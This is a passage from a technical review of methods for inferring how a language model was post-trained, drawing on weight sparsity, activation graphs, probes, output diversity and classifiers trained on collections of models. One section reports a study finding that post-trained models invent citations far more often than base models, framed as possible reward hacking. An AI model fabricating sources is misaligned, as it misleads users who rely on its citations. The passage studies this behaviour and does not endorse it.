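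Like Instella-MoE, Tülu 3 changes the learning rate with the training stage. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for DPO. OLMo 2 adapted the same recipe, so its learning rates probably differ between stages in a similar way.

A classifier that measures sparsity or update size may therefore be identifying SFT stages by their learning rate. It would score well on these releases but fail on a model whose developer ran SFT at a low rate. The learning rate may also explain why a simple sparsity cutoff misclassifies Tülu 3's DPO stage as reinforcement learning, since that stage used a lower rate than is typical of reinforcement learning.

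The relative size of the weight change has the same weakness. If a typical weight is 0.015 and the updates go in random directions, a thousand updates would move it by about 0.2% at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 2% at $10^{-5}$. The usual difference in learning rate between SFT and reinforcement learning could therefore account for much of the gap that Qi and colleagues found between those stages.

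The best controlled evidence comes from distillation. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama student to match the token probabilities of an eight-billion-parameter teacher. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the training answers, separately from the learning rate and the form of the loss. Each run lasted 150 steps, and the experiments covered three reasoning tasks with three seeds per configuration.

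At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, between 85.3% and 89.6% of weights stayed within $10^{-6}$ of their starting values. At $5\times10^{-5}$, between 51.9% and 60.0% did. Whether the answers came from the teacher or the student mattered far less, and in every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. A tighter tolerance of $10^{-8}$ led to the same main conclusions.

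These figures are close to what we would expect if rounding erased small updates at each step instead of letting them accumulate. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a single update survives rounding only in weights below about 0.013. Miahi and Belilovsky measured a median weight of 0.012 in a slightly larger Llama 3.2 model, so about half the weights would be too large for an update to change them.

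This result counts against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that sparsity mainly reflects how close the training text is to the model's own. It is not conclusive, because the runs were short and the teacher belonged to the same model family as the student, so their answers may have been similar. It is still a serious problem for a threshold classifier, because labeling a run as reinforcement learning whenever more than 27.5% of weights are unchanged would flag both ranges, although distillation used no reward.

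Training stage and learning rate are linked partly for technical reasons. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$, and Rajani and colleagues found that neither SFT nor GRPO worked well at the other's rate. A developer therefore can't freely raise the learning rate to make reinforcement learning resemble SFT. Lowering the SFT rate is easier, though it somewhat reduces performance. A dense update is therefore some evidence against a short reinforcement learning run on all the weights, but a sparse update could come from either method.

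### Run length, adapters and optimizers

Longer reinforcement learning runs weaken even that inference. Wu and colleagues followed the 1- and 4-billion-parameter EvoLM models through PPO and found that sparsity gradually fell, while accuracy fluctuated rather than improving steadily. In one of Zhu and colleagues' own runs, more weights had also changed at each successive checkpoint (steps 240, 720 and 1,200), but the rows and columns with the most changes stayed the same.

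In published checkpoints, too, longer training tends to change more weights. ProRL, a reinforcement learning project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps, which left 38.4% of the model's weights unchanged. Three other GRPO models from the same starting checkpoint kept 45.5% to 53.8% of their weights unchanged. The training data also differed, so run length may not be the only cause. A cutoff based on short runs could misclassify a long reinforcement learning run as SFT, and a brief SFT stage could be misclassified as reinforcement learning.

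Rounding affects LoRA training differently. Small updates can accumulate in the adapter, and the original weights are rounded only once, when the developer merges the adapter into them. LoRA training also tends to use higher learning rates. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026), the LoRA rates were 10 to 100 times the published rates for training all the weights.

Adapters usually cover only the attention and MLP matrices, so the output head doesn't change, and a test that looks for SFT there would miss it. Rounding during the merge can also hide the low rank of the weight difference that would otherwise identify an adapter, because the rounding errors aren't low-rank. A sharp drop in the singular values of the difference is therefore a better sign of an adapter than the number that are exactly zero.

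Some developers train adapters on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits, as Piskorz and colleagues did when they applied GRPO to their teachers. If a developer merged the adapter into that compressed copy, the weight difference would include compression error in nearly every weight, so a light reinforcement learning run would appear to have changed nearly all of them.

The rounding arithmetic also depends on the use of Adam. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, without weight decay, an Adam update can't exceed $\eta\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1-\beta_2)}$ in a long run, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two running averages forget old gradients. The limit is 10 times the learning rate at common default settings and 1.41 times at the settings they list for OLMo 2. Plain stochastic gradient descent has no such limit, because its update is the learning rate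 times the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky caution that their results may not carry over to other optimizers such as Muon. Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Mukherjee and colleagues that found the choice of optimizer strongly affects sparsity.

### Separating the method from its settings

A convincing experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint and vary the method and the learning rate independently. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning at a single shared rate could mislead, because the difference between two methods can depend on the rate. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* compares distillation on every token with distillation on a selected few. The difference in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points and not statistically significant at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, but it grew to 34 points at five times that rate.

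The usable range is narrow, but Tülu 3's SFT rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ suggests that SFT can work near the upper limit for GRPO. Researchers could test SFT on another model's answers, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and GRPO, each at three learning rates with three seeds. These 27 runs are practical with a one-billion-parameter model. Saving the 32-bit master weights at regular intervals would let researchers convert the weights to any number format afterwards and plot each measurement against run length.

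Researchers could compare SFT and GRPO runs at the same learning rate and step, and again at points where the weights have moved the same relative distance. If the two methods still differ in sparsity, rotation or the location of changes at equal distance, and by more than reruns of one method do, the measurement would carry information about the method. If the results coincide, the measurement reflects only the settings.

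Researchers could measure some of these effects on existing checkpoints, without new training. Huang and colleagues' Pythia models use the same learning rate for SFT and PPO, and Olmo 3.1's extended run isolates the effect of run length.

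## Measurements from activations and outputs

An investigator can also run both checkpoints on the same text and compare their activations and outputs. This comparison captures the combined effect of all the weight changes, including those too small to interpret individually. But the results depend on the text chosen and vary between repeated training runs.

### Features that are active together

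For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of a few thousand numbers, and a single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary of features. In one common design, it turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $z$ and then reconstructs the activations from them:

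$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat h$ is close to $h$. Many of the resulting features correspond to something recognisable, such as digits or program code.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* uses SAEs trained on the base model Qwen3-1.7B, with 32,768 features of which 50 are active at a time. The researchers ran each checkpoint on 500 passages from the Pile and recorded the features at the last token in layers 14 and 22. The connection between feature $i$ in layer 14 and feature $j$ in layer 22 has the strength

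$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i^{(14)}(x)\,z_j^{(22)}(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the passages. A connection is strong if the two features tend to be active together. With 50 active features in each layer, a passage has at most 2,500 non-zero products, and the researchers counted the largest 2,000. They kept the 10,000 strongest connections overall, which form a graph of the checkpoint.

The displacement between two checkpoints is one minus the Jaccard overlap of their sets of connections. If $n$ of the 10,000 connections in each set differ, the displacement is $2n/(10{,}000+n)$, so replacing 300 gives about 0.058. The same SAEs were applied to every checkpoint, so a given feature number always refers to the same dictionary entry. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the base, SFT and GRPO checkpoints about equally well, which makes it less likely that they missed a large change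 after training.

### How far SFT, DPO and GRPO move the graph

The researchers trained the base model on function calling, the task of writing correctly formatted calls to software tools. They repeated each recipe with different random seeds and compared how far each trained model was from the base model with how far the trained models were from one another (the rerun band).

| Training | Between reruns | From the base model | Runs outside the band |
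|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on all weights, 29 steps | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO on all weights, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

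The change from SFT is clearly larger than the variation between SFT runs. SFT replaced roughly 300 of the 10,000 connections, while two SFT runs differed in fewer than 200. The result held with a larger set of 20 SFT reruns, which matters because the number of runs limits how certain a band can be. It also held on Llama 3.1 8B, where SFT moved the graph by about 0.045 and reruns differed by at most 0.026.

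DPO is at the edge of its band. At 29 steps, the SFT and DPO ranges don't overlap, but SFT used a learning rate ten times as high, so the settings could again explain the difference between methods. The DPO runs also trained on less data, 398 preference pairs compared with 900 SFT examples.

The GRPO runs moved no further from the base model than they were from one another, so the measurement can't distinguish them from reruns. GRPO still changed the model's behaviour, raising accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. The result also doesn't rule out an internal change that all the GRPO runs share. The researchers call these runs "light" GRPO and don't extend the result to long runs on mathematics.

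Graphs from function-calling prompts varied about 25 times as much between reruns as graphs from general text, and even SFT no longer stood out. An investigator who picks test text close to the suspected training task may therefore lose sensitivity.

This experiment detects a particular SFT recipe, not SFT in general. With the same data, learning rate and number of steps, SFT on all the weights moved the graph five times as far as SFT with an adapter, so no single displacement identifies a stage as SFT. An investigator also needs to rerun the recipe to build a band, which is possible when checking a declared recipe but not when the recipe is unknown.

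### What the graph reveals about SFT

The researchers looked for connections that SFT had weakened. They found 138 that ranked among the 10,000 strongest in the base model and all the GRPO models but not in the SFT model. Of these, 86 led to the same feature, which responds to numbers, spaces and markup and is active on 62% of tokens. One plausible explanation is that SFT taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate text.

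But switching off the earlier features affected that later feature at least as strongly in the SFT model as in the base model. The features were less active together after SFT, but there was no sign that the earlier ones had less influence on the later one. An investigator could use the weaker connections as a statistical trace of this SFT run, but not as evidence that SFT removed a mechanism.

Detection doesn't depend on the SAE's learned features. When the researchers replaced its encoder with random directions, keeping the same dictionary size and number of active features, SFT still stood out clearly, this time from the spread of the GRPO runs. Comparing the layer-22 activations directly, without a dictionary, also placed every SFT run outside its own band. A trained dictionary helps to name what changed, but a measurement that takes less compute may be enough to detect a change.

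### A false signature and a withdrawn result

In the GRPO model's graph, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total connection strength. Chance would produce about 33%, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the strengths among the base model's connections. A reader could easily mistake this concentration for a sign of reinforcement learning.

The base model's figure was already 42.7% before any reinforcement learning. An investigator who examined only the finished model would have attributed to GRPO a property that came from pretraining. Comparing the finished model with a known starting model prevents this error, though it could recur if the investigator mistakes a post-trained checkpoint for the base model.

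*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* also withdraws an earlier reading that longer training made DPO easier to detect. In the original graphs, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from none of four at 12 steps to two at 29 steps and all four at 60.

The cause was partly the hardware. The researchers had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others. When they rebuilt the base graph on a newer GPU, with the same weights, code and text, it moved by 0.037, which is about the difference between two training runs. They then rebuilt all the graphs on one type of GPU, and the counts became three, one and three. The likely reason is that different types of GPU round intermediate calculations differently, which changes the order of connections near the 10,000 cutoff.

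The size of this hardware effect suggests that any small disturbance may produce a displacement of roughly 0.03 on this model. That would explain why DPO's average displacement barely changed between 12 and 60 steps, and why the GRPO runs scored at a similar level. A measurement with such a floor would detect large changes well but could not reliably rank small ones.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The researchers applied the same method to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 lineage, using public SAEs trained on the Llama 3.1 base model. Because Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 share a DPO checkpoint, the researchers could measure the PPO and GRPO branches separately. The table also shows the overlap between the 32 features that receive the most connection strength before each stage and the 32 that receive the most after it.

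| Comparison | Displacement | Overlap of top 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 0.331 | 0.73 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.204 | 0.73 |
| DPO to Tülu 3 (PPO) | 0.042 | 0.94 |
| DPO to Tülu 3.1 (GRPO) | 0.094 | 0.88 |
| Tülu 3 to Tülu 3.1 | 0.097 | Not reported |

SFT and DPO account for most of the movement in the Tülu 3 graph, and both RLVR branches stay much closer to their starting checkpoint. The DPO stage moved the graph more than three times as far as LoRA-based SFT moved the Qwen graph. Even allowing for the different models and dictionaries, a cutoff calibrated on the small Qwen experiment would probably misclassify Tülu 3's DPO stage as SFT.

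The GRPO branch moved more than twice as far as the PPO branch, but this isn't enough to tell the algorithms apart because the branches also differ in their training settings. The table also covers only one lineage, and no Tülu 3 stage has a rerun band, so we don't know what a second run of any stage would have produced.

Repeating the analysis on OLMo 2 would help, but the researchers found no public SAE weights trained on its base models. The random-direction result suggests that random dictionaries might work instead on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, though they would not reveal what the changed features represent.

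### Features specific to one model

An SAE trained on the base model may miss features that appear only after training. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from two or more models at once. Each feature gets a separate output vector for each model, and the lengths of those vectors show which model uses it more. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, scored each feature as

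$$\text{NRN}_k=\frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

where $d_k$ is the output vector for feature $k$ and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to the trained model.

One study trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Most features scored near 0.5 under both methods, but SFT also produced many features with scores above 0.8, while GRPO produced few extreme scores, high or low. A crosscoder trained jointly on the base, SFT and GRPO models showed the same pattern, as did an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

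The design is stronger than a comparison of unrelated public models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The SFT answers came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while GRPO trained on the model's own answers. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times as high. Either difference could produce more new features. Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the result for each base model compares one SFT run with one GRPO run, which isn't enough to identify a method.

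Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints at 20% intervals during training. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same from early on, while the GRPO list kept changing until near the end. This difference could be a useful sign because it reflects the course of training and not just its size. But if few GRPO features score far from 0.5, the top 50 may be nearly tied, and small fluctuations would reorder them. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that feature numbers from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond.

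In another experiment, they identified 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model that were more active after GRPO on questions that the GRPO model answered correctly but the base model did not. When they artificially strengthened those features in the base model, it answered 21% to 38% of such questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. The base model could already use the features, so their presence should not be treated as a sign of reinforcement learning. An investigator would have to measure how strongly they are active and compare that with the starting model.

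### Recall across post-training

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses probes to study a basic memory task. Each prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, adds unrelated text, and then asks for one name's task. Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded whether the model answered correctly and whether a probe could recover the correct answer from its activations.

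The four main checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B each received 400 test prompts. The base model failed 194 times, the SFT checkpoint 58, the DPO checkpoint 49 and the final model 48. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at SFT and then levelled off.

The drop at SFT is far too large to be sampling noise, but the later changes could be noise. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of a difference between two counts near 50 is about nine failures. The improvement after DPO is about one standard error, and the change after RLVR is a single prompt. This test could therefore show that an OLMo 2 checkpoint is no longer the base model, but not whether it has been through DPO or RLVR.

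The improvement at SFT may not be specific to SFT either, because any training that teaches a model to follow a prompt could have a similar effect. The released package doesn't include the raw trials behind the counts, so checking the result would require repeating the measurement on the public checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in the Olmo 3 RL-Zero code run. Over 2,400 steps of GRPO, accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%. A probe trained on the base model's activations also became less accurate on later checkpoints, falling from 86.4% to 71.4%. When Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79.2%, though elsewhere they describe the retrained probe as showing no trend.

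The gap between the old and new probes suggests that the activations changed form, so a probe calibrated on a starting model may need retraining before use on a later one. The experiment has no matching SFT run, so it doesn't show whether this change is specific to GRPO.

Recall improved after SFT and fell after reinforcement learning, but the two results come from different base models and the GRPO run rewarded only code, so the difference may not be due to the training method. A fairer test would compare Olmo 3's Think SFT checkpoint with its RL-Zero models for mathematics, code and instruction following, which share a base model. If recall fell only in the code run, the measurement would be detecting the training task and not the method.

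### Diversity of reasoning

An investigator can collect a model's outputs without access to its weights. One promising measurement is how many different solutions a model produces for the same problem. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per problem from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They grouped answers that shared many short sequences of characters, then counted the correct and incorrect groups separately.

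Reinforcement learning reduced the numbers of distinct correct and distinct incorrect solutions, whether training started from a base model or an SFT model. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning increased the number of correct solutions, but many incorrect ones remained.

The researchers also split the answers into sentences, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and drew a graph of how the reasoning moved between groups. They ranked the groups by how often the model visited them and measured how steeply the frequency fell with rank. Reinforcement learning made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, which means the model relied more heavily on a small set of steps. SFT reduced the steepness to about a third.

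The opposite directions make this a better candidate for identifying a method than a difference in magnitude alone. But the models came from different developers. At 7 billion parameters, for example, the SFT model was DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, and the reinforcement learning model was Oat-Zero, which other researchers trained on different data. The measured differences therefore combine the effects of the method with those of the rest of the recipe.

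"SFT" here also includes training on long reasoning written by a stronger model, which introduces new ways to solve problems. SFT on a narrow set of answers could instead reduce variety, an effect O'Mahony and colleagues studied in Pythia. SFT on a model's own correct answers would be especially hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning, since it removes failed attempts in much the same way. A fall in diversity is therefore consistent with reinforcement learning but doesn't establish that it was used.

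### Invented citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent sources. The study covers all four stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model, then asked each checkpoint 900 questions about law, science and medicine under four prompts. Naboulsi used database searches and a language model with web access to check whether the cited works existed.

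On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated rate of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the increase came at SFT. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were 10 times the base level after SFT, 17 times after DPO, and still 17 times after the final stage, so fabrication can't be used to tell whether RLVR took place.

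Counting how often the models cite anything gives a clearer picture of the stages. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one citation, averaged over the four prompts.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7 | 66.6 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

DPO raised the rate by 17 to 21 percentage points in all three lineages, while the final stage changed it by half a point or less. A classifier could probably use that jump to separate Ai2's SFT checkpoints from its DPO checkpoints. It might fail on other developers' models, because OLMo 2 adapted Tülu 3's recipe and the preference data may have favoured answers that cite sources. DPO on data that favoured short, unsourced answers could lower the rate.

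When Naboulsi asked explicitly for citations, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three base models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

Naboulsi then added Qwen2.5-72B, whose base model behaved like a post-trained one. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The paper does not explain this result, but instruction data in pretraining could be the cause. A classifier based on the first three lineages would have identified the model as post-trained, although its developer labels it a base model.

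Naboulsi also trained a simple model to distinguish post-trained answers from base-model answers using four surface features of citations, including their number and format. Trained on Tülu 3, it picked the post-trained answer in 85.8% of 3,600 OLMo 2 pairs, and in 78.8% of pairs when the two answers differed by at most one citation. This is useful evidence that an output pattern can transfer between lineages, but the pattern identifies post-training in general, and an investigator who already has the starting model needs to know which method was applied to it.

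### Testing whether RLVR used a particular prompt

Tests for whether a text was in SFT data often check whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. These tests work poorly for RLVR, because the model generates its own answers during training and there may be no fixed answer to test.

The model's behaviour on the prompt could still provide evidence. If reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions, it might do so most on the prompts used in training. An investigator could sample many answers to suspected training prompts and to new prompts of similar difficulty, from both the earlier and later checkpoints. If diversity fell more on the suspected prompts, that would suggest they were used in training. The published RLVR prompts for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are known positives for such a test.

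Some prompts in the training data would leave little trace. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight will be correct in about 66% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Training can also improve performance on similar problems, which would narrow the performance gap between prompts used in training and new ones.

A positive result would be direct evidence that a prompt was in the training data, but only indirect evidence of the training method. The same prompt may have appeared in SFT or DPO, which could also have narrowed the model's answers. The WildTrace benchmark avoids this ambiguity by giving the training method in advance. To use prompt membership as evidence of RLVR, a researcher would need to show that the test is positive for prompts used in RLVR and negative when the same prompts appear only in SFT or DPO.

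## Classifiers trained on purpose-built collections of models

The main open releases contain 45 post-trained checkpoints in total, too few to both train and test a classifier with many inputs. Public repositories hold far more models but few reliable labels. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 1.5 million models, of which over 60% have no documentation and fewer than 30% name the model they came from. Researchers who want labelled examples therefore often train many small models themselves, using recipes they choose and record.

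### From recipes to a classifier

Researchers train models with a chosen set of recipes, fit a classifier to numerical representations of those models, and test it on held-out models. These representations can be hand-designed features, such as update sparsity, or the weights themselves.

The training recipes in the collection largely determine what the classifier learns. Choosing the learning rate, data, run length and seed independently of the training method keeps the classifier from using them to identify the method. A random train-test split can put near-identical runs on both sides, so holding out whole datasets, recipes or base models is a stricter test.

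Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) built one of the larger collections for *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. They trained 4,000 language models of 3.8 to 5.1 million parameters each on Shakespeare, choosing each model's learning rate, batch size and training length at random. They then fine-tuned a randomly chosen half on Wikipedia, so a model's original settings do not predict whether it was fine-tuned.

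### Reordered neurons and graph metanetworks

Raw weights are awkward inputs because many different sets of weights compute the same function. In a simple MLP layer with input $x$ and weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, reordering the neurons leaves the output unchanged:

$$\phi(xW_1P)\,P^\top W_2=\phi(xW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that shuffles the neurons and $\phi$ is a function applied to each neuron separately. A layer of 640 neurons has 640! equivalent orderings, and a classifier that reads the weights as a plain list treats each one as a different input. Attention adds further freedom. In the models Wolanowsky and colleagues study, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights has no effect, because only their product matters. (Llama and OLMo models rotate queries and keys by position before multiplying them, which removes much of this freedom.)

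A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. A graph metanetwork represents neurons as nodes and weights as the edges between them. It repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours, using the same calculation everywhere, so the order of the neurons makes no difference.

Transformers need extra structure in the graph because some of their parts must be reordered together. If feature 5 becomes feature 9 in one layer, it must become feature 9 in every layer. Wolanowsky and colleagues add weightless edges that tie the copies of a feature together, and one version of their graph also has a node for each attention head. They prove that two sets of weights give equivalent graphs exactly when one of the symmetries they handle turns one set into the other. For the version with attention-head nodes, this result requires a mild mathematical condition.

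The method was tested on three tasks. One, predicting the mixture of training data, used a separate population of 3,000 models, each with 91,000 to 150,000 parameters, trained on varying proportions of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. The other two used the 4,000 larger models.

| Task | Measure | New graph method | Earlier graph method | Best plain-list method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
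| Predict the data mixture | Average error per share | 11.9 points | 14.4 points | 19.5 points |
| Detect fine-tuning | Accuracy | 86.1% | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| Locate the changed weights | Accuracy | 95.2% | 90.4% | 75.9% |

The plain-list methods did no better than a constant guess at detecting fine-tuning. They scored 75.9% at locating which weights had changed, close to what a classifier would score by labeling every weight unchanged.

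These tasks are hard because the metanetwork is given only the finished model. An investigator with the starting checkpoint could detect and locate fine-tuning by subtraction. All the fine-tuned models were also trained with LoRA on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show that a metanetwork can distinguish between training methods. The approach would also be hard to scale, because even the more compact version of the graph has an edge for every weight, or seven billion edges for a 7-billion-parameter model.

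### Models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning normally keeps a model's existing arrangement of neurons, so two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor can be compared weight by weight, without a graph.

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, measured how much a common ancestor helps. They trained two populations of 500 small image classifiers, each model on 25 of 50 classes. In one population, every model started from the same briefly trained network, and in the other, each started from its own random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from a model's weights which classes it had learned. Accuracy was 84.4% with the common ancestor and 50.2% without it, where chance is 50%.

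Adding models from other ancestors to the training set lowered accuracy on the original family. Accuracy fell from 84.4% with one family to 68.6% with three, and recovered only to 72.4% with four. The researchers therefore fit a separate classifier, or expert, for each family.

Even a linear classifier can need more than a billion parameters when its input is a large weight matrix. Their method, ProbeX, instead learns a few input vectors, passes them through the matrix and classifies the responses:

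$$\mathbf{y}=T\sum_l M_l\,\text{ReLU}\big(V^\top X^\top \mathbf{u}_l\big)$$

Here $X$ is the weight matrix being examined, the $\mathbf{u}_l$ are learned input vectors, and $V$, $M_l$ and $T$ are learned matrices that compress the responses into a prediction $\mathbf{y}$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on one layer takes less than ten minutes on a small GPU. Horwitz and colleagues evaluated ProbeX on 14,000 models from five families. ProbeX matched fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to text descriptions of their training data with 89.8% accuracy.

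ProbeX requires the investigator to know a model's family and to have labelled models from that family to train on. In training forensics, the family is known whenever the starting model is known. But ProbeX predicts what a model was trained on, and these results do not show that an expert fitted to Llama would work on OLMo.

Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about mixed collections. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, they trained one network to compress and reconstruct the weights of 2,000 varied vision models from Hugging Face, and it often outperformed networks trained on laboratory collections. A similar network, which could be trained without labels, might supply useful features for language models, but researchers would still need models with known training methods to fit a classifier to those features.

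### Recovering the training data

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight difference between a base model $\theta_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\theta_1$ to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in the fine-tuning set. The method assumes access to both models and to labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, covering the same categories.

WARP first creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the two models, in the simplest version by averaging their weights in different proportions. At each artificial checkpoint $\tilde\theta_t$, it asks how far training on a sample would push the model towards its final weights:

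$$m_{i,t}=\frac{\langle -g_i(\tilde\theta_t),\,\theta_1-\tilde\theta_t\rangle}{\|\theta_1-\tilde\theta_t\|}$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the direction that most increases the loss on sample $i$, so training on that sample would move the weights roughly along $-g_i$. A category with high average scores probably made up a large share of the data. A small neural network, fitted to models with known mixtures, converts the scores into proportions.

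For each of four text datasets, the researchers fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, on 40 different mixtures. They repeatedly fitted the network on 32 mixtures and tested it on the other eight. WARP's average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Testing samples individually for membership gave errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points, and assuming equal shares gave 15.4. On the dataset with ten categories, WARP barely improved on equal shares for GPT-2, with an error of 6.4 points compared with 6.9.

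Finding suitable data is harder without samples from the original source. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the investigator knows the optimizer, the number of steps, and the weights before and after fine-tuning. Its method, SELECT, searches public text for documents whose combined gradient points towards the final weights. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

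On a news-classification task, a model retrained on 1,000 documents chosen by SELECT reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for random documents and 88.3% for the true training data. SELECT also worked for SFT on web documents. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a perplexity (prediction error) of 2.30 with SELECT's documents, 3.31 with random documents, and 2.01 with the true data. But on the 1-billion-parameter version, choosing the most predictable documents did almost as well, with a perplexity of 2.63 compared with 2.61 for SELECT.

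The selected text can be a useful substitute without closely resembling the original. In the SFT experiments, the documents chosen by SELECT were about as far from the true data as random documents were, with distances of 1.329 and 1.331. An investigator couldn't treat the selected documents as evidence of what the developer used.

Both methods compute gradients from a supervised loss, so they take the training method as given. A forensic version could instead hold the data fixed and compare how well the gradients of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning losses match the weight difference. Neither paper tests this, and Huang and colleagues leave multi-stage post-training to future work.

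### An audit of 100 trained policies

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) is a good example of how to test a forensic method. The method is meant to detect whether a company used customers' private documents in reinforcement learning. An auditor plants documents containing a rare trigger and gives better feedback to answers with a distinctive style, such as a short sequence of emoji. If the company trains on those documents, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when the trigger appears.

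The auditor needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Each model's score is the average increase in the log-probability of the planted style when the trigger is present. For each of two datasets, the researchers trained 100 policies (models trained by reinforcement learning), 50 with the documents and 50 without. They varied the random seed and the division of documents from run to run.

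The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.756 on one dataset and 0.762 on the other. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With 50 policies in each group there are 2,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.756 means that the violating policy scored higher in about 1,890 of them.

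AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of compliant policies, the audit detected 67% of violating ones on the first dataset. Half the policies in the experiment were violating, so 87% of flags were correct. If only one policy in ten were violating, about 43% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

The test is sound because it counts each policy once, however many prompts go into its score. A researcher who trained one policy of each kind and asked both 1,000 questions would still have only two cases. Even with 100 policies, the 90% interval for the AUROC was 0.665 to 0.842, and the interval for the detection rate was 33% to 77%. The number of models a validation needs depends on how narrow those intervals have to be.

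Every policy in this audit went through reinforcement learning, so the audit tests whether particular data was used. A classifier for training methods would need the same design, but with the two groups trained by different methods.

### Matched collections that could supply method labels

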